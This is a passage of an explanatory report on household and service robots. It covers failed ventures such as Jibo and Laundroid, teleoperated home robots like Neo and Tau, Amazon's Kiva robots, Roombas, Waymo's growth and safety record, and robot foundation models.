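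Breakdowns are also harder to deal with in homes. In a warehouse, an attendant might reach a jammed robot in two minutes, but in a home only the owner can help, and they may be at work until six. Epoch AI argues that speed matters less in homes because a robot can work while its owner is out, so even one five times slower than a person would keep its value. That is right, but the robot then has to finish the job without help. If tidying a house takes 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the robot completes all of them only 37% of the time. It would do much better if it could leave a sock it failed to pick up and move on to the next one.

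Household robots also face the difficulty of working around children and pets, whereas Amazon's Vulcan arm works in an area without people.

Epoch AI calls transfer the main bottleneck for household robots. Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models for robots, collected up to nine hours of training data for most of the chores in a challenge called the Robot Olympics, and its robots then succeeded about 52% of the time. If a robot needed nine hours of demonstrations for every chore in every new home, teaching it ten chores would take 90 hours. A household that spends an hour a day on those chores would need three months to get that time back, however fast the robot worked.

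### Jibo and Kuri

Jibo, a talking tabletop robot about a foot tall, avoided these problems because it never had to pick anything up. The MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal founded the company that made it, which began taking orders in July 2014 and promised delivery in late 2015. Customers received it in autumn 2017, when it cost $899. Jibo could turn towards people, recognise their faces, take photographs and answer simple questions. The company had raised about $70 million, but it laid off most of its staff in 2018 and sold its assets that November. In March 2019 the robots played owners a message saying that the servers they relied on would soon shut down.

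Mayfield Robotics, a startup owned by the German engineering group Bosch, unveiled Kuri, a $699 home robot, in January 2017. Kuri drove through the house on wheels and recorded short videos of family life, but it had no arms. Mayfield stopped production in July 2018, saying that Bosch had found no place for the business.

Neither robot did any housework, so their failure is little evidence of how hard housework is for robots. Their problem was that a much cheaper product did most of the same things. Amazon's Echo speaker also answered questions and played music, and by late 2016 a small version cost $50, an eighteenth of Jibo's price. Robot vacuum cleaners, by contrast, sold in large numbers because they cleaned the floor.

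### Laundroid and FoldiMate

Seven Dreamers and FoldiMate took on a real chore, folding laundry. Laundroid, Seven Dreamers' folding cabinet, did the whole job from a pile of clean clothes, but the company put its price at about $16,000. It also jammed when a reporter for *The Verge* put a black T-shirt into it at a trade fair in January 2018. Staff needed about 15 minutes to get the shirt out, and said the machine's cameras could not recognise the colour.

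FoldiMate aimed to sell its laundry-folding machine for about $980. It kept the machine simple by leaving the hardest step to the owner, who had to clip each garment on by hand. The machine could not fold socks, underwear or bed sheets. FoldiMate showed a working prototype in January 2019 and closed in 2021 without bringing the machine to market.

Suppose a household washes four loads a week with 25 garments in each, and a person folds a garment in 15 seconds. Folding then takes about 22 hours a year, worth $433 at $20 an hour. Laundroid would take 37 years to repay its price, or about 18 if folding by hand took twice as long. If clipping each garment into FoldiMate's machine took five seconds, the machine would save $289 a year and repay a price of $980 in 3.4 years. That is a reasonable bargain if the machine lasts that long and seldom jams, but FoldiMate never showed that it could sell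 one at that price.

### Everyday Robots

Both laundry companies needed to reach the market before their money ran out. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was under much less pressure. It spent seven years and "a small Google fortune" on its Everyday Robots project, according to Axios' *The slow road to smart robots*. By February 2023, when Alphabet closed the project, its one-armed robots on wheels were cleaning researchers' desks and sorting trash. Those jobs are useful, but they are easier to do in an office than in a home.

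Alphabet had announced 12,000 job cuts a month earlier, so the closure may reflect cost-cutting as much as disappointment with the robots. Google Research also took on some of the staff and their work. Still, Alphabet would have been less likely to close a project with a product nearly ready to sell.

The project's experts disagreed about how to teach a robot even to pick up an apple from a table. Some wanted to combine machine learning with step-by-step instructions written by people. Others, including Google co-founder Larry Page, wanted the robot to learn the entire task from data, an approach called end-to-end learning. Everyday Robots had a little over 100 robots. Hans Peter Brondmo, who ran the project, later concluded that for anything beyond narrow tasks, end-to-end learning would take data from "many, many thousands, maybe even millions of robots" working in the real world.

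If Brondmo is right, household robots will not work until thousands of them have collected data in people's homes, but people will not buy that many robots before they work.

### Results for six household chores

Physical Intelligence has since made more progress with less data than Brondmo's estimate suggests. It trained a model on data from about 104 homes, and by the company's account, robots using the model could tidy bedrooms in homes that weren't in the training data. They did almost as well as robots trained in the test homes, although they often failed on the first try. This is some of the best evidence of transfer in Epoch AI's study. The study describes the following results for household chores.

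| Chore and stage | What robots have done | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry (validated in lab) | Folded T-shirts, towels and jeans, including 50 unfamiliar items in a new home | Commercial use on mixed clothing |
| Tidying a bedroom (validated in lab) | Put clothes in baskets, put loose items away and made beds in unfamiliar homes | Reliable success at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen (significant limits in lab) | Loaded and started a dishwasher, wiped counters, cleaned a greasy pan | One robot that does the whole job; tests with dried food or a nearly full dishwasher |
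| Taking out the trash (significant limits in lab) | Carried a bag out of a building; dropped one into an outdoor bin | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it |
| Watering plants (significant limits in lab) | Walked to a plant and poured, partly onto the leaves and the floor | Better aim; new plants and rooms |
| Cooking simple meals (early research) | Cooked meat and shrimp, made an omelette and a sandwich | Pasta, salad and new recipes learned from a few examples |

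The chores near the top of the table are mostly those where a robot can undo its mistakes. If a sock misses the basket, the robot can pick it up again. A torn trash bag is harder to put right, and overcooked pasta can't be fixed. Cooking also depends on timing, so a robot can't pause while it works out what to do next. Even in the best cooking demonstrations, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients.

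Kitchen cleaning is further along than its rating may suggest. Figure's robot loads the dishwasher, adds detergent and starts the wash at about 60% of human speed. But it cannot handle forks and knives, and Figure has not shown it in another kitchen. A robot from the startup Sunday has handled cutlery, but at no more than a quarter of human speed.

#### T-shirts, jeans and towels

Physical Intelligence reports that its robot succeeds at folding T-shirts and shorts 95% of the time and harder items such as jeans 75% of the time. In a basket with 15 easy items and 5 hard ones, the robot would on average fold two badly. Most people could accept that, since refolding two garments takes less than a minute.

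DYNA Robotics has much higher success rates because it gives its robots much easier laundry. In one 24-hour run, its robot folded more than 850 napkins without human intervention and with a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. Customers accepted 99% of the more than 200,000 towels that DYNA folded commercially and rejected about 2,000.

At the pace of the napkin run, one robot working day and night would fold about 77,000 items in three months, so DYNA must have used several robots for the towels or folded them much faster. Either way, this is paid work on a scale Laundroid never approached.

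A commercial laundry can give a robot only towels, just as Amazon gives its robots only the items they can handle. In a home, someone would still have to fold everything else. DYNA's later model folds about 40 shirts an hour, of different fabrics and sizes, and has worked in an office lobby and a parking lot. Those results suggest the company could move on to more varied laundry, but it has not yet done so commercially.

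#### What a household might pay

Epoch AI expects a large market for a robot that folds laundry and cleans with more than 90% reliability, even at $20,000. An American cleaner costs $175 a visit on average, so a robot that replaced weekly visits would pay for itself in 2.2 years. But like the calculations for fry cooks, this assumes the robot replaces all of the worker's labor. If it did only a third of the cleaner's work and cut the cleaning bill by a third, payback would take 6.6 years. Most households don't pay for weekly cleaning at all, so for them the robot would be a new expense that buys free time.

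### Home robots on sale in 2025 and 2026

Companies have started taking money for household robots that cannot yet do most of this work alone. They fill the gap with teleoperation.

#### Neo

1X, a company in California, opened orders for a humanoid robot called Neo in October 2025. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X promised that Neo would fold laundry, organise shelves and tidy rooms, but according to The Robot Report, the tasks it would do from the first day were opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off the lights at night. If Neo did not know a chore, the owner could book a 1X employee to guide it remotely, which would also help train it.

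Notebookcheck reported that 1X had not specified which of Neo's functions would work without human help at launch, and that a person was remotely controlling an earlier version when a journalist tested it, although it was apparently very good with a vacuum cleaner. 1X has since announced a new AI model and said in a press release that Neo could act "across countless scenarios". But Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, wrote in February that the robot still needed help, and in October the Russian technology magazine Computerra described it as controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

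1X is producing Neo at a factory in Hayward and plans to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. On that schedule, the earliest buyers could wait 14 months.

The monthly price can't cover much human help. If an operator costs 1X $20 an hour, $499 pays for about 25 hours a month, or 50 minutes a day, even with a free robot. 1X can offer that much help to early customers to collect data, but it could not make a profit this way.

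#### Tau Robotics

Tau Robotics sells cleaning by the hour, not the robot itself. In late July 2026 it began sending humanoids to homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that the robots vacuum, wipe counters, empty the trash and clear light clutter. Tau rules out ladders, outdoor work, biohazards and anything involving medication or cash.

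Reports differ on how much the robots do themselves. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes technicians who supervise the robots' AI and step in when a robot gets stuck. Tau's website, quoted in KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, describes one trained operator who controls the robot during the visit. *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026) also reports that the robots are not autonomous. Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, told CBS News that people mostly direct where the robot vacuums. Each robot therefore takes up about an hour of a person's time for every hour it works, however much the AI contributes.

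Min reported that Tau had cleaned more than 50 homes after about a month. Customers can book only one hour at a time, though they can pay $60 for two robots. Tau admits that the robots are slower and less capable than a human cleaner. Tau also requires an adult to stay home for the whole visit. Tammie Siew, one of the first customers, found the robot's stumbling almost endearing and was happy to stay home and read a book if it meant not having to clean the toilet.

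Tau probably loses money on each visit. Each robot costs $50,000 to make. If a robot worked five hours a day, 300 days a year for three years, it would cost $11 for each hour of cleaning. An operator paid $20 an hour would bring the total to $31, before transport costs.

But Tau also gets video from inside people's homes, because the robot's cameras record throughout the visit. Tau uses the footage to train its AI and keeps it indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. The Gadgeteer (2026) points out that even then, Tau cannot undo what a model has already learned from the footage. Recording during visits is one way out of the circular problem that Brondmo's estimate implies, because customers pay for the remote operator's work while the robot gathers data. Tau wants to do 1,000 cleanings a week by 2027. At an hour each, those would produce 52,000 hours of recordings a year, more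 than 800 times the 60 hours that Figure used to train its package sorter.

Koch expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told CBS News that the science needed another decade. They disagree largely about whether a lot of data will be enough. Figure's results suggest that each improvement takes far more data than the last, but Figure's robot worked at one conveyor, while Tau's robots would work in thousands of rooms.

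#### Other robots

In May 2026, a startup called Gatsby charged $150 to have a humanoid robot clean an apartment. People are calling it the first paid cleaning by a humanoid in the United States, according to geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*. The robot "worked alone in the apartment" for about three hours, but this doesn't show that it was autonomous, since a person can control a robot from elsewhere.

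The Chinese company X Square sends an AI-operated robot to homes in Beijing and Shenzhen with a human cleaner, and an engineer helps the robot into the apartment. AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) reports that three hours cost 149 yuan ($22) and describes such services as largely a way to gather data. That price can hardly cover the cleaner, the engineer and the robot. One of the cleaners told AFP that the robot had "reduced the workload a bit".

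Weave Robotics makes a more modest promise. New Atlas reports that its Isaac 0 stands in one place and folds laundry, with a person stepping in remotely to neaten the last part of the fold. Weave was taking pre-orders for a machine meant to do much the same job as Laundroid, but remote help gives it a way to handle garments that would have jammed Laundroid's cabinet.

The cheapest of these robots is the Nori A3, which costs $1,688. In *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, Ghoshal (2026) says that users can customise and teach it, but suggests that it may not suit everyone. Its maker planned a second batch of only 100. The Nori A3 avoids Laundroid's high price, but an owner who has to teach it every chore still faces the problem of poor transfer.

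### Brooks on hands and falls

Rodney Brooks, who built humanoid robots at MIT in the 1990s, thinks humanoids will disappoint their investors. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be near people unless someone invents new mechanical systems. Brooks has a commercial interest, because his current company makes wheeled carts for warehouses, but he also has decades of experience with robot arms and hands.

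#### Dexterity

Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data. People use touch constantly, as when they find a key at the bottom of a bag or shift several coins within one hand. Video does not record what the fingers feel, and touch has no standard method of recording and storage as images and text do. Training mainly on video therefore leaves out much of what a model would need to imitate. Brooks adds that companies mostly show slow pinch grips, and that he has seen no videos of robots grasping things they cannot see or handling several small objects in one hand.

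Fernholz reports two replies in *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*. Some researchers think they can add touch sensors, or use the data a robot records about its own movements while a person controls it. Neo's newest hands already sense touch and control their force, according to Vargas. Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, says robots don't need human-level dexterity to be worth having.

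Velagapudi's reply is the stronger one. Physical Intelligence's robots fold laundry and make beds with simple two-fingered grippers. Brooks also allows that dexterity may "improve markedly" within ten years, so a robot could do a good deal of housework without contradicting his prediction. He disputes the promise of a robot that can do everything a person can.

Elon Musk has made that kind of promise about Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, including that it will be an excellent surgeon. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Musk moved the first customer deliveries to late 2027, citing hands, durability and AI. This is good evidence for Brooks's view that hands are hard, because Musk had a strong incentive to say otherwise.

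#### Safety near people

A walking robot has to balance, and the motors that keep it upright can hurt someone if it falls. Brooks says he would not go within three feet of one. Goldberg says a fallen robot may thrash as it tries to get up, and he would not want one "anywhere near a child or a baby".

A robot's size greatly affects how hard it hits the ground when it falls. If one robot is twice as tall as another with the same proportions, it weighs about eight times as much and falls from twice the height, so it lands with about 16 times the energy. Many companies are therefore making lighter robots. Brooks objects that a light robot cannot carry much or help an elderly person out of bed, although care for the elderly is one of the main reasons people give for building humanoids.

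The usual safety button doesn't solve the problem either. It cuts power to the motors on a factory robot, but a balancing robot without power may fall on whoever pressed the button. Brooks's Baxter robot had a circuit that braked its arms when the power went off, and he thinks someone may find a similar solution for humanoids.

1X told Fernholz that new mechanisms make Neo "uniquely safe and compliant around people". Tau's technicians watch for people who come too close and can make a robot lie down on the floor. This is better than cutting the power, but it works only if the robot still has its balance. If Tau phases out the technicians, its software will have to take over this safety work as well as the cleaning. Figure would not discuss its technology with Fernholz. Its former head of product safety has sued the company, alleging that it fired him for trying to introduce strict safety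 guidelines. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance.

Aaron Prather of ASTM International, which sets technical standards, does not consider humanoid robots inherently unsafe but says they need clear guidelines, especially in homes, where nobody has trained to work beside them.

Some of Brooks's other complaints are dated or too harsh. He writes that humanoids run for minutes on a battery, but Neo lasts four hours. He also writes that they have done no practical work, but Figure's robots worked at BMW for 11 months. His complaint that every plan for homes depends on a remote operator has held up much better, since Neo, Tau's cleaners and Weave's laundry folder all rely on one.

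Brooks expects successful humanoids to have wheels, and some to have one arm or three. Wheels would make falls less likely but are little use on stairs. That is a small loss for now, because Koch says Tau's robots can't walk upstairs either.

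## Robots that did reach large-scale use

Most startups fail whatever they make, so a list of famous failures cannot show why robot ventures fail. Shikhar Ghosh of Harvard Business School found in 2012 that about three-quarters of venture-backed American companies never returned their investors' money. If three in four robot startups also disappoint, robotics may be no harder a business than any other. Momentum Machines, Zume and Seven Dreamers aren't a fair sample even of robot startups, because people remember them for failing after big promises.

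Suppose that 75 of 100 robot startups fail, and that 60 of those 75 had released an impressive video before they had a product. If 20 of the 25 survivors had also done so, the share is 80% in both groups, and the videos don't explain the failures. Someone who studies only the failures wouldn't see the survivors' share, and may conclude that showing off early ruins companies.

Amazon's shelf-moving robots, robot vacuum cleaners and Waymo's driverless taxis are three successes to compare with the failures. The comparison can suggest which conditions matter, but three cases are few, and it can't show how often robot ventures succeed.

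### Amazon's shelf-moving robots

Amazon got its shelf-carrying robots by buying Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company, for $775 million in 2012. Mick Mountz had founded Kiva in 2003 after working at Webvan, an online grocer that collapsed partly because filling orders cost too much. Warehouse workers spent much of their day walking between shelves, and Kiva's robots brought the shelves to them instead.

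The robots drive on a flat floor with a grid of barcode stickers. Each robot reads the stickers with a camera on its underside to determine its exact position. Central software reserves the squares ahead of each robot so that no two enter the same square at once, and fences keep people out, so the robots don't have to recognise pedestrians or predict what other vehicles will do. If a robot misses a sticker, it stops, the software sends the others around it, and a worker fetches it.

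Amazon thus avoided most of the difficulty of navigation by controlling the floor. Most of the company's million-plus robots have only limited autonomy, Epoch AI notes, but they were still valuable because workers had spent so many paid hours walking. Analysts at Deutsche Bank estimated in 2016 that the robots cut a warehouse's operating costs by about 20%, or $22 million. At that rate, the savings at 35 warehouses would match what Amazon paid for Kiva, before counting the cost of building the robots.

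Kiva's early customers, such as the office-supplies chain Staples, were using its robots within about three years of the company's founding, so robots do not always take long to go from demonstration to use. But reaching a very large scale took much longer. Amazon had about 15,000 robots at the end of 2014 and passed a million in mid-2025, doubling the number about every 21 months, though the later total includes other kinds of robot.

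### Robot vacuum cleaners and the end of iRobot

People won't cover their living rooms in barcode stickers to help a vacuum cleaner navigate. iRobot, the company Brooks co-founded, succeeded in homes by choosing vacuuming, a chore in which mistakes hardly matter. Its first Roomba went on sale in 2002 for $199. It had no map of the room, so it drove until it bumped into something, then turned and carried on. Sensors on its underside stopped it from falling down stairs.

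Random navigation works for a robot vacuum because it can clean the same floor repeatedly. If it moves at random for long enough to cover the floor's area k times, it misses a share of about e^(−k). With k = 3, it misses 5%. If it takes a different random route the next day, only 0.25% of the floor goes uncleaned on both days. The true figure is higher because real rooms have corners the robot can never reach, but missed spots only leave the floor slightly less clean.

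Roombas failed badly in one edge case: when they ran over a pet's mess, they spread it through the house. iRobot didn't introduce a model that it promised would recognise and avoid the mess until 2021, 19 years after the first Roomba. By then it had sold tens of millions of robots, since most owners either had no pet or could check the floor first.

Epoch AI puts the market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at $10 billion and reports that it should double within five years. iRobot won't share in much of that growth. Its revenue fell from $1.56 billion in 2021 to $682 million in 2024, as Chinese rivals such as Roborock sold robots that mapped rooms with lasers and also mopped, often at lower prices. Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion in 2022 but dropped the deal in January 2024, when European regulators were likely to block it. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy and agreed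 to transfer ownership to Picea, the Chinese company that manufactured its robots.

A robot company's bankruptcy is weak evidence about when machines will do a job. iRobot and Seven Dreamers both went bankrupt, but iRobot sold more than 50 million robots, while Seven Dreamers never sold any of its laundry-folding machines. The number of machines in use is better evidence.

### Waymo's driverless cars

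Self-driving cars took much longer. They drive on public roads, which weren't built for them and where mistakes can do serious harm. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls a 1987 talk about a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. He rode in a Google prototype in 2012. In 2009, Google had begun the project that became Waymo, and Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

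Driverless service therefore came 33 years after the Munich demonstration, or eight years after Brooks's ride. The second figure drops to six if service is dated to late 2018, when Waymo started charging some Phoenix passengers, usually with a safety driver in the car. Eight years is the fairer figure, because a taxi with a safety driver saves no labour.

Part of the delay comes from how much driving it takes to show that the cars are safe. Waymo estimates that human drivers on comparable roads have a crash causing serious injury or death about once every five million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its cars are at least as safe. A single drive, like the perfect one Karpathy took around Palo Alto in 2014, is far too short to show this.

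#### The service in late 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Later that month, Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the cars served 15 American cities. Waymo took from 2020 to 2024 to expand from one city to four, but only from February to October 2026 to expand from six metropolitan areas to 15 cities, so entering a new city has become easier.

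Most of the new services are small. Waymo was letting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa join gradually after tens of thousands had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in Denver (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). San Francisco and Los Angeles together have just over half of the fleet.

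Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that this was a record, up 50% on a year earlier. The latest national figure is from February, when 3,000 cars gave just over 400,000 rides a week. Waymo had 4,000 cars in October. If they were as busy as the cars in February, they gave about 530,000 rides a week.

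#### Remote help

When a Waymo car's software can't determine how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote helper. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the helpers answer specific questions but don't drive, and that the software can reject their advice. About 70 helpers were on duty at any time in February, one for every 43 cars, and Waymo provided about 34 rides for each hour a helper worked. A taxi driver might manage two or three rides an hour, so remote help takes less than a tenth of the labour that taxi drivers would need for the same rides. Waymo also needs people to clean, charge and rescue the cars, but it doesn't say how many.

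It is harder to establish how often the helpers step in. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven self-driving companies it questioned refused to say. California's regulator publishes the number of stops at which remote staff helped a Waymo car. Hubbard counts 161,824 in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every 100 rides or one every 206 miles. Some of these stops happened while the car was empty, so at least 96% of rides had none. Cars may also get answers from remote staff while moving, which this count would not include.

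A 96% success rate would be poor for a warehouse robot, but it is enough for driverless cars because a car that needs help can usually stop and wait for a helper to respond remotely. At the rate of stops in California, the four million miles Waymo drove each week in February would produce fewer than two stops an hour for each helper on duty. Either the helpers spend much of their time waiting, or stops are only a small part of their work.

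Remote help can also cause errors. The senator's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote helper gave the car incorrect information. Waymo's software could have rejected the advice but followed it.

#### Safety

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 that people would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

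The company calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that federal law requires, and an independent study largely supports them. IIHS examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. For all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, the reduction was 68%. That reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin the cars' crash rate was 4% higher than people's, though the sample was small.

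The results apply only to the places where Waymo has chosen to drive. Waymo's cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and its human benchmark excludes freeways. Fatal crashes are also too rare to compare separately. American drivers have a little over one per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three over the distance Waymo has driven.

#### Late and still small, or late and then fast

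Brooks is right that Waymo's scale is tiny. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and at its February pace Waymo accounts for roughly one in 15,000 of them. In 2018 Waymo announced agreements for up to 82,000 Chrysler and Jaguar vehicles, about 20 times its current fleet. Measured against its announced scale, Waymo underdelivered just as Berkshire Grey did, and a list of failures written in 2022 could reasonably have included it. Some ventures on today's lists may also be late rather than failed.

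The case that robotaxis arrived late but then spread fast rests on Waymo's growth since 2023. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which described a million weekly rides as likely by early 2026. The actual figure in February 2026 was just over 400,000.

Waymo would have to grow about 150-fold, or double a little more than seven times, to reach 1% of American driving. How long that would take depends heavily on which period's growth rate one assumes will continue.

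| Period | Doubling time | Time to reach 1% of US driving |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly rides, May 2023 to April 2025 | 5 months | 3 years |
| Planned fleet, October 2026 to the end of 2027 | 6 months | 4 years |
| Weekly rides, April 2025 to February 2026 | 15 months | 9 years |
| Californian rides, September 2025 to September 2026 | 21 months | 12 years |

The Californian figure is too pessimistic for the whole country because it misses nearly all the new cities. But rides have clearly grown more slowly since early 2025, and the faster pace now depends on Waymo's plan to expand its fleet. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. When the plan became public in October, Waymo had to add 4,000 cars in about ten weeks to meet the 2026 target, after adding 1,000 in the previous eight months.

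Adding cars will increase Waymo's ridership only if there is enough demand. In the third quarter, Waymo drove 18% more miles in California than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and 47.9% of its miles had no passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that Waymo may have been moving cars for its expansion, or that a pause in freeway driving may have left cars poorly positioned. September's record makes a lasting shortage of riders less likely.

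Waymo also has yet to show that it can recover its costs. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that contains it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's own loss is unknown because the division includes other businesses. Investors still put in $16 billion in February, and lenders added $5 billion in October.

Waymo arrived late, grew quickly from 2023 to early 2025, and still accounts for a small share of driving. Brooks argues that technologies need more than 50 years of large-scale deployment to reshape an economy. Even at the slowest pace in the table, Waymo would handle half of American driving in about 22 years. Growth would almost certainly slow as the easiest cities filled up, so the calculation doesn't refute Brooks, but 50 years does look like a cautious estimate for one industry.

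### What the successes had in common

Amazon's shelf robots and robot vacuums meet the same four conditions. They work in a controlled or forgiving setting, their errors do little harm or are easy to recover from, their task is narrow, and they do enough work to repay their fixed costs. The table rates the other ventures on these conditions. The ratings are judgments made with knowledge of how each venture turned out.

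| Venture | Controlled or forgiving setting | Cheap or recoverable errors | Narrow task | Enough volume | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's shelf robots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Over a million robots, including other types |
| Robot vacuums | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tens of millions sold |
| Waymo | Partly | Partly | No | Not yet | 4,000 cars |
| Cruise (driverless taxis) | Partly | Partly | No | No | Closed |
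| Infinite Kitchen | Yes | Yes | Yes | In busy restaurants | Just over 20 in use when sold |
| Creator's burger machine | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Closed |
| Miso's Flippy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 14 robots at the end of 2025 |
| Zume's pizza vans | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Abandoned |
| Berkshire Grey's picking robots | Partly | Partly | No | No | Far below forecast |
| Laundroid | Partly | Partly | No | No | Never sold |
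| Kroger's closed grocery centres | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Closed |
| Bossa Nova's shelf scanner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Contract ended |

Flippy and the centres that Kroger closed had a controlled setting, recoverable errors and a narrow task, as the two big successes did, but there wasn't enough work for them at their locations. An easy technical problem was evidently not enough for success. Volume of work separates the successes from the failures better than any other column in the table.

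It is partly circular to say that these robots succeeded because they had enough work to repay their fixed costs, since a venture that repays its fixed costs has succeeded almost by definition. The volume of work is useful for forecasting only if someone can estimate it beforehand, which is often possible. A restaurant can count its hours of frying, and a grocer can count the online orders near a proposed warehouse. Amazon knew how many hours its workers spent walking. A $199 vacuum cleaner needs to do very little work to justify its price, but no ordinary household has enough laundry to justify a $16,000 folding machine.

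Bossa Nova's shelf scanner is an exception to the pattern. It met the first three conditions but lost out to Walmart's own employees, much as Jibo, the talking tabletop robot, did to a cheap speaker. These cases suggest a fifth condition, that nothing cheaper can do most of the same job.

Waymo is the opposite exception, because it reached routine service without fully meeting any of the four conditions. Its cars drive among unpredictable people, their worst errors can kill, and they must handle almost everything that happens on a city street. Waymo created some of the missing conditions itself by mapping roads, limiting where its cars go and paying people to assist the cars remotely. That took more than a decade and many billions of dollars, which few robot startups could have raised.

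Even that much money didn't guarantee success. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, which also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco with help from remote staff. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

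## Whether general-purpose AI models remove the robots' bottlenecks

Few robot companies could put as much time and money into cooking or laundry as Waymo put into driving. Many now hope general-purpose AI models will spare them most of that work, because such models learn from a broad range of data before they are trained for a particular job. If the companies are right, the failures of the past decade will be a poor guide to how quickly robots improve in the next.

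### How a robot foundation model works

A robot foundation model is a neural network trained on broad data, which developers then adapt to particular robots and tasks. Figure, Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence use a type called a vision-language-action model. It starts as a model of images and text, so it can tell a mug from a bowl before it is trained to control a robot.

Developers then train it on recordings of robots at work. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of the Robot Olympics explains that a person makes these recordings by steering the robot through a task hundreds of times. The recordings pair the camera images from each moment with how the person moved the robot. Training adjusts the network until it responds to similar images and instructions with similar movements.

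In use, the network receives the latest camera images and an instruction, such as The Robot Report's example, "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". It produces motor commands for a brief movement, then repeats the process with new images. These show the effect of the last movement, so the robot can correct a grasp that is going wrong.

Epoch AI describes three other approaches. 1X derives movements from a model that generates video, SkildAI trains its models on simulated robots with many kinds of bodies, and Generalist AI relies on a large collection of recordings from real robots. All of these companies are betting that broad training followed by adaptation works better than training a new model for each task.

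Broad training should help with transfer because it makes shortcuts less useful. A network that has seen only one mug on one table can succeed by learning where that mug's edge appears in the picture, then fail when someone moves the lamp. A network trained on thousands of objects in hundreds of rooms does better by learning what the objects have in common, such as handles that are good to grip.

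A model can recognise an object and still handle it badly. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a model identified a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

In one of the larger tests of broad against narrow training, the Toyota Research Institute adapted a broadly trained model to individual tasks and compared it with models each trained on a single task, using 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. According to Epoch AI, the broadly trained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks.

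This is good evidence that broad training gives developers a better starting point. It is weaker evidence about transfer, since Toyota's researchers still trained the model further for each task. A model can also beat a specialist model without being reliable enough for paid work. Epoch AI adds that the tasks robots already do commercially are simpler, and that purpose-built systems work well for them.

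### Language models that control robots

In autumn 2026, researchers found that some language models could control robots without being built for it. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth attempt was strikingly good. In earlier tests, Anthropic had found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, and did better when they supervised a separate controller trained for movement.

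In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested newer models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised ten household and light industrial tasks, five times per task, keeping only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

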